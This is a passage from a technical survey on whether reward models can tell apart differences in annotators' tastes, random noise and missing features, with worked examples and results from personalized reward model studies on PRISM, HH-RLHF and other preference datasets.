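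Compiani and colleagues also applied their method to purchases in 40 product categories on Amazon. A plain logit predicted that, on average, 22% of buyers would switch to a product's closest substitute, while models with features from text or images predicted 47%. They had no data on second choices to check these figures against. The most useful source of features was hard to guess in advance. Reviews worked best for shirts, and images did surprisingly well for Xbox games. So if a developer fits personal weights to one frozen embedding and finds little disagreement, that result may reflect the choice of embedding more than the annotators' tastes.

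### Attributes that rarely conflict

A network that learns its own features can also fail to separate two attributes because they rarely conflict in the training pairs. Suppose one annotator cares only about truthfulness and another only about instruction-following. If the more truthful response usually also follows the instructions better, the annotators will mostly make the same choices, and a single feature that blends the two attributes will fit both annotators.

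Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a formula for how often such conflicts occur. If the differences in the two attributes follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, they have opposite signs in a share 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs. The share is 50% for uncorrelated attributes, 28% at a correlation of 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. Truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

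One experiment trained reward models on UltraFeedback texts with labels from a known rule, which gave truthfulness a weight of 0.25 and instruction-following 0.75. As the correlation between the two attributes in the training pairs rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs in which the attributes conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. All the labels came from the same rule, so the experiment shows only that the model had trouble telling the attributes apart. But people who weigh the two attributes differently would disagree on the pairs that the model got wrong.

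### When the prompt reveals who is asking

Suppose half the annotators are doctors and half are patients, and all of them ask about medicines. Doctors have a weight of +1 on technical detail, and patients have −1. A doctor writes "metformin dose at eGFR 35?", while a patient writes "can I take metformin if my kidneys are weak?" When one response has one more unit of technical detail than the other, doctors choose it 73% of the time and patients choose it 27% of the time.

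A model with personal weights gives annotator u the reward w_u · a(response), where a is the list of the response's attributes, here only technical detail. Now let s(prompt) be +1 for clinical wording and −1 for everyday wording. If every doctor uses clinical wording and every patient everyday wording, the single reward

r(prompt, response) = s(prompt) × a(response)

is equal to the personal reward in every comparison. More generally, if the prompt determines who wrote it, a single reward can be

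r(prompt, response) = w_u(prompt) · a(response)

where u(prompt) is the author of the prompt. A network that processes the prompt and the response together can compute such a function. In a factorized model, s(prompt) × a(response) can be the feature, and everyone can have a weight of 1 on it. Doctors and patients then have opposite tastes, but the estimated taste heterogeneity is zero. The fit gives no warning, since the log-likelihood is the same as with personal weights.

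*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes conditional reward modelling, in which the developer adds the user's identifier to the beginning of the prompt and trains one reward model for everyone. A person's wording and choice of topic can serve as a less reliable identifier, even when the developer doesn't add one.

The single reward might also be the right description. Perhaps doctors and patients have the same tastes, and everyone wants technical answers to technical questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the similar example that people generally want summaries to be more concise than creative writing. The two explanations differ only in cells of the table that have no data.

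| Chance of choosing the more technical response | Clinical wording | Everyday wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 73% | No data (73% if tastes differ, 27% if the question matters) |
| Patient | No data (27% if tastes differ, 73% if the question matters) | 27% |

The same gap that made a difference in material look like a difference in taste with the maths and factual questions can also hide real differences in taste. If a model has both personal weights and features that depend on the prompt, a penalty on personal deviations will favour attributing these differences to the prompt.

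### Untypical questions

When a doctor asks a question in everyday language, perhaps because they are in a hurry, the single reward predicts a 27% chance that they will prefer the technical answer, while the true chance is 73%.

A few untypical questions in the training data help only a little. Suppose doctors and patients each use the other group's wording in 10% of their prompts. The single reward's weight on detail falls from 1 to 0.78 for clinical wording and rises from −1 to −0.78 for everyday wording. For the doctor's everyday question, the model predicts a 32% chance that the doctor prefers the detailed answer, still far too low. Yet it predicts 68.5% of all choices correctly, against 73.1% for a model with the right personal weights, because nine out of ten prompts are typical.

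Over 1,000 comparisons, the log-likelihood is −693 for a coin toss, −623 for the single reward and −582 for the personal weights. Adding personal weights would therefore raise the log-likelihood by 111 in a model that ignores the wording, but by only 41 in a model that already uses it. A developer who measures taste differences by this improvement will find them much smaller in the second model, although the annotators are the same.

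Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a related case with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others are about harmlessness. The harmlessness prompts are often attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, so they differ from the helpfulness prompts. An earlier project had added synthetic labels so that each comparison had a label for both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treated the objectives as two groups of annotators and varied how often a group's prompts matched its objective. The prompt gives no information about the group at 50% and identifies it completely at 100%.

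The models received the group label directly. One model shared features across groups and had a separate output component, or head, for each group. Another version also penalized features from which a second network could guess the group. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons.

| Matching prompts in training | Separate heads, matching prompts | Separate heads, other prompts | With penalty, matching prompts | With penalty, other prompts |
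|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.0% | 62.9% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 67.9% | 56.3% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 67.9% | 53.8% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

When prompts revealed the group completely (100%), both models did little better than chance on untypical prompts, even when given the judging group. This may be partly because the helpfulness head was never trained on prompts meant to elicit harm. But at 90%, the penalty raised accuracy on untypical prompts by 2.6 points, which suggests that the features had partly encoded the group. At 100%, the penalty did not help because the training data contained neither group's preferences on the other's prompts. The exact figures also depend on the synthetic labels, and both models were somewhat worse on untypical prompts even when the prompt carried no information about the group.

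### Do reward models recognise their annotators?

Papers on personalisation often argue that a single reward averages out conflicting tastes. Lee and colleagues give the example of two users with the same prompt, one who prefers a formal response and one who prefers a casual one, so that the two responses end up with about the same reward. The argument holds if both users send an identical prompt, but it is weaker when users write their own.

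In PRISM, each prompt has one annotator, so the prompt identifies the person. A large enough network could in principle memorise who wrote each prompt, although this would help with new prompts only if one person's prompts resemble each other. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs several people to judge the same prompt, so they could not use PRISM directly. They used language models to add judgements until each prompt had preferences from 50 users. The prompt then no longer identifies the person, but most of the preferences are simulated.

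Some indirect evidence comes from real annotators. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many random subsets of the annotators in PRISM and in the English part of Community Alignment. They measured memorisation of a comparison as the difference in accuracy on it between models trained with that comparison and models trained without it. The models received the conversation so far and the response, but no information about the annotator.

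In Community Alignment, annotator characteristics were the second most important group of predictors of memorisation, mainly because the models did much worse on unseen comparisons by people with at most a secondary education. Most of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their topics or English proficiency. They conclude that the models memorise this trait through people's prompts and preferences. But the same result could occur if the group had tastes that other people's labels did not predict. Showing that a model recognises the group would require changing the cues in the prompt while keeping the request the same. In PRISM, where annotators wrote all their own prompts, their characteristics predicted memorisation only modestly.

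Researchers have used matched prompts of this kind on chatbots. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 50 scenarios in which the user's messages contain either cues to a demographic group, such as foods or hobbies, or neutral material in their place. The user never names the group. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites studies in which language models inferred users' race, gender, age or income and answered in line with stereotypes about them. Since chatbots can pick up such cues, reward models built from similar networks plausibly can too. However, the person asking may not share the tastes that a stereotype assigns to their group.

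*P-GenRM* (2026) reports evidence that models do not always use these cues well. In a preliminary test on PRISM, OpenAI's o3, a language model from April 2025, judged which responses users would prefer. It was more accurate when the prompt included descriptions of the users' preferences, or when it was asked to infer a persona for the user before scoring. The researchers take this as a sign that current models may not infer preferences well by themselves. But o3 was not trained on PRISM's labels, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of examples which kinds of prompt go with which choices.

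## Which kinds of feedback separate taste, noise and missing features

In the length example, a researcher with a thousand comparisons from groups A and B would learn nothing about correctness from a million more of the same kind. Other kinds of labels can help. Annotators can judge the same pair twice, report no preference, choose among several responses, or judge pairs that other annotators have also judged. Each of these rules out only some explanations of a disagreement.

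### One anonymous label per pair

Many preference datasets record which response won but not who chose it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such labels can establish about a single pair. Imagine that annotators could answer +1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for neither, and that we could ask each of them about the pair many times. Each annotator would then have an average answer m between −1 and +1. Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities:

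- the aggregate preference μ is the average of m over annotators;
- the persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m over annotators;
- the non-binary mass α is the share of answers that are 0.

They assume that an annotator who would have answered 0 picks either response with equal probability when forced to choose, so the first response wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the labels. Their theorem is that anonymous labels determine only μ, so every combination of τ and α with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fits the labels equally well.

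Suppose the first response wins 70% of the time, so that μ = 0.4. This could happen in several ways. If every annotator chooses it 70% of the time, τ = 0. If 70% of annotators always choose it and 30% never do, τ = 0.84. If 40% always prefer it and the other 60% have no preference, α = 0.6 and τ = 0.24.

A 50/50 split leaves even more room. The table shows three populations that produce it, and how each would answer other kinds of questions.

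| Population | τ | α | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives two different answers | "Neither", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two responses | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer the first, half the second | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the noise in the first population, personalise the model for the second, and ask people in the third a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses anonymous labels to tell two such populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

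This framework has no features and treats each pair separately. μ includes whatever annotators have in common, whether or not a reward model has a feature for it.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for how much the difference in reward between two responses varies across annotators, measured by its variance. Without information about who gave which label, no M-estimator can estimate this variance consistently, meaning that more data need not bring the estimate closer to the truth. M-estimators are methods that minimise an average loss over the data, and they include nearly all ways of training a reward model.

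For example, if every annotator's reward difference is 1, the first response wins 73% of the time. It also wins 73% of the time if half the annotators have a difference of 3 and the other half have a difference of 0.04. In the second case, the average difference is 1.52 instead of 1, and the variance is 2.2 instead of 0.

Anonymous labels can even favour the response with the lower average utility. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer the second by 4, the first wins 52% of the time, but its average utility is 0.5 lower. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if people's utilities vary symmetrically around their average, as in a mixed logit with normally distributed tastes, the response that wins more than half the time has the higher average utility. A developer who accepts this assumption can rank responses by average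 utility without knowing how much people differ.

### Fitting a spread to anonymous labels

Some methods nevertheless estimate a spread of preferences without knowing who gave which label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, circumstances only the annotator can see, the instructions the annotator followed, and random error.

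Their model gives each response a mean M and a standard deviation s instead of a single score. In one version, it predicts that response a beats response b with probability

Φ((M_a − M_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ here is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 76%. To summarise a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate r², the variance of the means over responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average s². A low r² indicates a lot of hidden context.

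They tested this on HH-RLHF. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected that something was missing from the combined data, which the researchers knew was the annotators' instructions. Someone who saw only the 0.53 might have concluded that the annotators had very different values.

Random error can produce the same result. If everyone has the same tastes but judges each response with a new bell-curve error each time, the formula above describes their choices exactly, with s as the size of the error. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues made the utility of some responses depend on a hidden variable, and the model correctly gave these responses a large spread. They note that such a spread could represent either irrationality or an unobserved variable.

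A developer can sometimes use the spread without knowing its source. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A second model estimated a distribution of scores for each response and compared responses using a value near the bottom of that distribution. It ranked the harmful response higher 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

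*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) adapts the mixed logit to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO multiplies every reward difference by the same number β before applying the logistic function. MixDPO instead draws β from a distribution and estimates the distribution's shape during training. Because β is always positive and multiplies the whole reward difference, varying β can represent strong and weak preferences but not opposite ones. MixDPO also averages over β separately for each comparison, so it ignores which labels came from the same person.

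Suppose length is the only feature, and β is 2 in half the comparisons and 0.5 in the other half. The longer response then wins 75% of the time if it is one unit longer and 86% of the time if it is two units longer. These figures have at least three explanations:

- Half the annotators care more about length than the other half do.
- Everyone has a weight of 0.5 on length and 2 on correctness, which the model omits. For half the prompts, correctness rises by 0.75 for each unit of length, and for the others it does not change with length.
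- Everyone has the same tastes but pays close attention only half the time.

The probabilities are identical in all three cases, so MixDPO would fit the same distribution of β. Imai and colleagues say that preference strength varies across individuals and contexts, which could cover several of these explanations. They treat HH-RLHF as relatively homogeneous because it has no demographic information, although Siththaranjan and colleagues found much hidden context in it.

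MixDPO improved overall performance by up to 11.2 points over ordinary DPO, which suggests that a variable β is useful for training, but the gain doesn't show where the variation in β comes from. Both methods minimise an average loss over anonymous labels, so by Shirali and colleagues' proof, neither can recover the variance between annotators without further assumptions.

### Repeated labels from one annotator

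To separate stable disagreement from passing noise, a developer can ask some annotators to judge the same pair twice. If each label is +1 or −1, the product of two labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is 1 minus twice the probability of disagreement.

For two labels from different annotators, the average product is μ², because the labels are independent and each averages μ. For two labels from one annotator, it is m², as long as the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Averaged over annotators, m² is μ² + τ, because the average of a square is the squared average plus the variance. Therefore

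P(two annotators disagree) = (1 − μ²)/2

P(one annotator gives two different answers) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and the first probability minus the second is τ/2.

Suppose different annotators disagree about a pair 37% of the time, and annotators who see it twice change their answer 20% of the time. The difference is 0.17, so τ = 0.34 on the scale from −1 to +1. The first equation gives μ² = 0.26, so one response wins about 75% of the labels. These figures would arise if four fifths of annotators chose that response 90% of the time and the other fifth chose it 17.5% of the time.

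The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent, given their stable preference. If a quarter of annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, the 20% falls to 15%, and the estimate of τ rises to 0.44. A mood that lasts the whole session also makes an annotator look more consistent, so the formula counts it as a stable preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data, where the answers were independent by construction.

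Sampling error is also large for a single pair. With 100 annotators who each judge it twice, the estimate of τ in this example has a margin of error of about 0.16, even if we know μ exactly. Pooling many pairs gives a more precise estimate of the average τ, but not of each pair's τ.

Shirali and colleagues use two labels from the same person to approximate the variance of reward differences. They divide the variance of the choice probabilities, τ/4, by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average reward difference. The approximation is rough when people differ a lot. For the population split into groups of four fifths and one fifth, it gives 3.5 instead of the true 2.2.

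Their method doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice. They train a network to predict the two labels that one person gives to any two pairs, then use it to predict how one person would label the same pair twice. If nobody in the data judged a pair twice, this prediction depends on which pairs the network treats as similar. An omitted attribute could therefore distort the estimate of how much people differ.

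More repeats also help measure how strong each person's preference is. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank language models by average utility when each user compares the same two models several times on one task. If a user chooses the first model W times out of d, one of its methods estimates the reward difference as H_W − H_{d−W}, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. For a user who chooses the first model 90% of the time, the true difference is 2.20. The estimate averages 0.80 with one comparison, 1.72 with five and 2.01 with ten.

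Because the bias shrinks this quickly, the number of repeats they need grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. They prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth. However, public data contain few repeats of any kind. In an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

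### Letting annotators choose neither

If annotators may answer "neither", α is the share who do, and μ is the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second. These labels do not determine τ. For example, if 30% choose the first response, 30% the second and 40% neither, the 60% who chose a response may have stable, opposite preferences, or they may all have been guessing.

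In the example with 37% and 20% disagreement, repeated labels determined τ, but α could be anything from 0 to 0.4. It can't be higher because people without a preference change their answer half the time, so if 40% of people had no preference, they would already account for all the changed answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated labels together with an option to abstain determine μ, τ and α.

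An answer of "neither" is still ambiguous, because the annotator may find the two responses equally good, refuse to judge them, or be unable to compare a kind response with an accurate one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses the Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model by adding ties as a third outcome. In this model, ties are most common when the two rewards are close. Few ties on a pair that splits annotators evenly would therefore suggest strong, opposite tastes, but only if we knew how readily people declare a tie.

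### Choices among three or more responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that having people choose among three responses can reveal differences in taste that choices between two don't, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. They start with a population in which half the people have a weight vector β and the other half have −β. Every pair of responses then splits 50/50, as it would if nobody cared about the features.

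Suppose a casual, a neutral and a formal response have formality values of −1, 0 and 1. Half the annotators weight formality at +2 and the other half at −2.

| Annotators | Choose casual | Choose neutral | Choose formal | Any two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over formality | 44% | 12% | 44% | 50/50 |
| Indifferent to formality | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50/50 |

The neutral response is both groups' second choice, so it wins half its pairs but rarely beats both of the others at once. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that such choices can determine the whole distribution of weights, if the features vary enough and the number of annotators is unlimited. Comparisons of pairs can also be enough when people share a taste whose direction we know, such as the dislike of high prices that made it possible to tell the divided patients from the indifferent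 ones.

This result assumes that the reward is linear in known features, so it does not directly apply to a reward model that learns its features. Such a model could fit the 44%, 12% and 44% without any differences in taste by scoring the neutral response 1.3 below the others, as if it had a fault everyone disliked. Also having people compare the same responses in pairs would help, because the neutral response would lose 79% of its comparisons with either of the others if it had such a fault, but 50% if tastes differed. Even then, people might be divided over an unmeasured attribute that varies with formality rather than formality itself.

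A full ranking contains more information than a single choice. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies latent classes of annotators who rank responses according to a Plackett-Luce model. This model treats a ranking as a series of logit choices, first of the best response, then of the best one left, and so on. Adapting an earlier theorem, the paper states that rankings of m responses cannot identify k classes if m is 2k − 1 or less. Two classes therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and three classes need at least six.

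Their example has two populations that rank four responses. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half rank them B, A, C, D. If each annotator ranks only two or three of the responses, both populations give the same results. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and a ranking of three responses can't include both pairs. A ranking of all four would distinguish the populations, and so would two linked labels from one annotator, on A against B and on C against D.

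This requirement is compatible with the result that a choice among three is enough, because the two rest on different assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues assume known features, so choices among some responses give information about all others with similar features. Li and colleagues let each class give any score to any response. A reward model that learns its features falls somewhere between the two, depending on how strongly its network ties the scores of different texts together.

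In a simulation with a small language model, Li and colleagues could not assign annotators to three or four classes better than chance using pairwise comparisons, but they recovered the classes using long enough rankings. Long rankings are tedious to collect, so they add responses from a language model, which they assume annotators would rank below the originals. When they checked this assumption with models trained on UltraFeedback, more than 81% of the added responses scored below the existing ones. But no person has judged the added responses, so the extra identifying power comes from the assumption rather than from new evidence about annotators.

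### Many annotators on the same pairs

In a crossed design, many annotators judge the same pairs and each annotator judges many pairs. This makes it possible to separate an effect that a pair has on everyone from one that it has on a particular person. Write annotator u's utility difference for pair p as

difference = model's prediction + s_p + t_up + ε

Here s_p is whatever the model misses that affects all annotators equally, t_up is a stable personal effect, and ε is new each time.

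Suppose the model gives both responses in every pair the same score and therefore predicts 50%. A missing attribute that everyone values may shift the true utility difference by +2 or −2, equally for all annotators of a pair. Alternatively, each annotator may have a personal effect of +2 or −2 on each pair, independently of the others. Or there may be only noise.

| What the model misses | Two annotators agree on a pair | One annotator gives the same answer twice |
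|---|---|---|
| An effect shared by everyone | 79% | 79% |
| A stable personal effect | 50% | 79% |
| Nothing but noise | 50% | 50% |

If each pair had one label, all three rows would look the same, because each response would win half the time. Labels from several annotators per pair separate the shared effect from the personal effect and noise, and repeated labels from the same annotator separate the personal effect from noise. When annotators agree on pairs to which the model gives even odds, the model is missing a shared effect, and personal weights are not the right remedy.

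A personal effect does not rule out a missing feature, however. Groups C and D have opposite tastes for caveats. If a pair differs by one unit of caveats and the model has no feature for caveats, the two groups' answers match the second row.

If each annotator judges many pairs, annotators also judge kinds of prompts they might not otherwise see. Group A would judge some factual questions, and doctors would judge some questions in everyday language. Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm for finding types of annotators assumes that every type is equally likely to see a given prompt. This is true when prompts are assigned at random, but doubtful when annotators write their own, as they did in PRISM. Community Alignment is partly crossed, since several people judged the same responses for some of its prompts.

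Shirali and colleagues consider a stricter design in which one annotator of every type judges each pair. The developer can then learn the average reward from the unanimous answers alone. In a Bradley-Terry model, an annotator's odds of choosing the first response are e raised to the reward difference. When the annotators all agree, the odds that they chose the first response rather than the second are the product of their individual odds, so their reward differences add up.

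For example, suppose two types prefer the first response by 1 and a third prefers the second by 3. The first response wins slightly more than half of all labels, although its average reward is lower. When all three types agree, the odds that they chose the first response are e^(1+1−3) = 0.37, so it wins 27% of the time.

Keeping only unanimous answers discards a lot of data, since only 9% of the answers in the example are unanimous. The developer must also know the annotator types in advance to recruit one of each. In a test with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average reward 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels.

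### A stable disagreement about what?

Repeated labels show that people differ stably about a pair, but not which attribute they differ over. Groups C and D have τ = 0.58 for a pair with one unit of caveats, and they would have the same τ if they disagreed equally strongly about response length. Saravanan and colleagues add that a stable difference need not be a difference in values. One annotator may have understood the task as judging accuracy and another as judging tone, and both will answer consistently.

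More response pairs can help show whether length or caveats explain people's preferences, if some long responses have few caveats. But a model that learns its own features can still mix length and caveats within those features without changing any prediction, so identifying the attribute takes further evidence, such as responses edited to change only one attribute.

| Data | Distinctions it supports | What it leaves open |
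|---|---|---|
| Many anonymous labels on one pair | Which response wins more often | Whether a split comes from taste, noise or lack of preference |
| The same, plus repeats by some annotators | Stable disagreement from passing noise | Which attribute people differ over; whether they understood the task differently |
| An option to choose neither | Lack of preference from a choice | Whether opposite choices are stable; why people chose neither |
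| One choice among three, with known features | Divided tastes from indifference | Whether an unmeasured attribute varies with the known ones |
| Rankings of enough responses | Several classes of annotators, where shorter rankings cannot identify them | Why the classes differ |
| Crossed design without repeats | Effects shared by all annotators from effects that are not shared | Whether a one-off disagreement is personal or noise |
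| Crossed design with repeats | Shared effects, stable personal effects and noise | Which attribute is responsible |

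## What personalized reward models have found with real annotators

Public preference datasets contain few repeated labels, so researchers usually use a simpler test for differences in taste. They fit a reward model that gives each annotator a weight vector, then check whether it predicts those annotators' choices on comparisons kept out of training better than a pooled model, which has one reward function for everyone. They usually measure this by accuracy, the share of these held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher.

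Higher accuracy doesn't prove that tastes differ, because separate length weights would also improve predictions for groups A and B, even though everyone in both groups wanted correct answers. A failure to improve is more informative because it counts against both real and apparent differences in taste, provided the model could have detected them.

Factorized reward models have produced large gains with simulated annotators, but small or disputed gains with people.

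### Simulated annotators

Barreto and colleagues' model predicted about 70% of the choices made by 500 new simulated people after seeing ten comparisons from each. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as annotators, eight for one dataset and ten for another. Such models tend to agree, so the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. The factorized model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. The researchers conjecture that its advantage would be larger with real people, because each reward model already averages over many annotators. Studies with people have not confirmed this so far.

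Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 simulated users with two traits each, such as a liking for concise responses, and had a language model choose for them. They also tested their method on PRISM, after adding simulated preferences. Personalized responses beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time with five answers from a new user, and 80% with ten. Responses written using each PRISM participant's own instructions won only 62% of the time. However, a language model also picked the winners, so the test shows that the method can recover a language model's idea of a person's taste.

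That idea may be inaccurate. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each of 530 real participants in the experiment they had completed. It reproduced the participants' overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted their individual judgements much less well than their own consistency would allow. It also chose different topics from the participants and favoured certain screen positions more strongly than they did.

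### Accuracy with people

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on two sets of human choices. The first, TL;DR, contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used 40 workers with about 4,000 comparisons each, learned the features from 20 of them, then fitted weights for the other 20 from 50 comparisons each. The second was PRISM, where they used 643 people to learn the features and 643 new people, with an average of fewer than four comparisons per person for learning.

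Lee and colleagues later tested LoRe and their own method, variational reward factorization (VRF), on the same datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged over familiar and new annotators.

| Data | Study | Pooled model | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per worker | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 65.6% | |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per worker | Bose and colleagues | 63.7% | 66.5% | |
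| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per worker | Lee and colleagues | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

On the summaries, LoRe beat the pooled model in both studies, but with 150 comparisons per worker it led by 2.8 points in one and 0.8 in the other. On PRISM, it led by 8.5 points in one study and had no lead in the other. On simulated annotators, Bose and colleagues reported 93.8% for LoRe against 86.4% for the pooled model, while Lee and colleagues found 89.0% against 90.4%. Bose and colleagues froze the embeddings of a pretrained reward model, while Lee and colleagues trained all of a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters.

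VRF was more accurate than the pooled model by 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on TL;DR. Some of this gain may have nothing to do with taste. VRF's training loss treats spread-out weights as a sign of uncertainty, and when Lee and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the pooled model. The personal weights therefore helped only with a loss that the pooled model did not use.

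A better shared network can improve accuracy as much as personal weights do. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled model with 7 billion parameters reached 64.0% accuracy on 278 PRISM participants whose choices it had not seen, about three points higher than a version with half a billion. *EXACT* (2026) instead tested separate reward models for individual PRISM participants, with about 20 comparisons each. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the underlying language model. *EXACT*'s figures come from samples of ten people, and the two studies used different test sets, so small gaps between their results mean little.

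### People who judged personalized responses

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights on features learned from simulated users. The other 15 pairs each contained GPT-4o's default response and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

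The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which suggests that the method worked much better for some volunteers than for others. But the comparison does not show that the gain came from differences in taste. If nearly all the volunteers liked shorter responses than GPT-4o writes by default, the method would have learned the same preference for each of the 28 and won each time. A comparison with responses adapted to a different volunteer would have distinguished the two explanations.

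*PRISM-X* included a control for shared tastes. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned and talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model trained further on everyone's PRISM choices. The third was trained similarly but also learned a weight vector for each participant, which determined how it combined a shared set of embeddings. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

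Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but the personal weights added only a marginal gain over pooled training. Their tastes may have changed in two years, which would hurt only the personalized model. The researchers also note that pooled training can personalize to some extent, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, as the doctors and patients did.

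### Disagreement in the ratings and in the selection of pairs

Other signs of disagreement in PRISM are hard to interpret as differences in taste. *PEARL* (2026) reports that participants' average ratings on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, which it treats as substantial disagreement. But two people whose averages differ by ten points may still rank the same responses in the same order. Participants also rated answers to different prompts, which could itself make their averages differ.

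Some benchmarks select contested comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built one from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users compared two chatbots. The researchers kept users with at least five comparisons, had a language model select prompts that seemed suited to personalization, and kept only pairs on which five automated judges strongly disagreed. This left 723 people from PRISM and 131 of the 13,383 from Chatbot Arena. The selection makes sense for comparing personalization methods, but accuracy on these pairs doesn't measure how much people differ in general. The judges may also disagree about a pair because the responses are almost equally good.

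### A formatting error that gave away the answer

When Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe's published code as a baseline for Reward Basis Decomposition, they found that it processed preferred and rejected responses differently. It stored the preferred response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a Python list, a data type that prints with brackets and quotation marks. If the preferred response was

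Paris is the capital.

a rejected response with the same words would reach the model as

['Paris is the capital.']

The model could therefore predict every choice from the punctuation. The held-out comparisons had the same fault, so testing on them did not expose it. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses alike, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly that of the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. They also removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns, where the list of rejected responses was empty and the code had embedded only a pair of brackets.

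In terms of the length example, the brackets are an unintended attribute that every annotator appears to dislike equally. A single feature with the same weight for everyone fits almost perfectly, which leaves nothing for personal weights to explain. Eldagla and colleagues observed this directly when all the basis rewards converged on the embedding direction that recorded the formatting. The fault would have made even annotators with real differences in taste look the same.

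The effect on LoRe's published results is less clear. Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team told them in private correspondence that the fault affected the accuracies in the paper. But Bose and colleagues reported 71% on PRISM, not 98%. Their pooled model used the same embeddings and should have benefited just as much from the brackets, yet it scored 62.5%. The published experiments may have contained only part of the fault, or a different form of it from the one in the code that the team later released. Still, Lee and colleagues got 60.0% for LoRe with a different network, which suggests that the original 71% was too high.

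### Removing the personal part of the weights

Reward Basis Decomposition separates shared weights from personal deviations, so one can test directly whether personal weights help by setting all the deviations to zero and measuring the change in accuracy. The rest of the model stays the same, whereas VRF and its pooled baseline differ in several ways.

Eldagla and colleagues computed all the features from frozen embeddings of Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They took 200 annotators from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English (median 225). They held out 20% of the conversation turns to choose settings and another 20% for testing. They also used 1,029 participants and 15,754 held-out comparisons from PRISM, a median of 15 comparisons per person.

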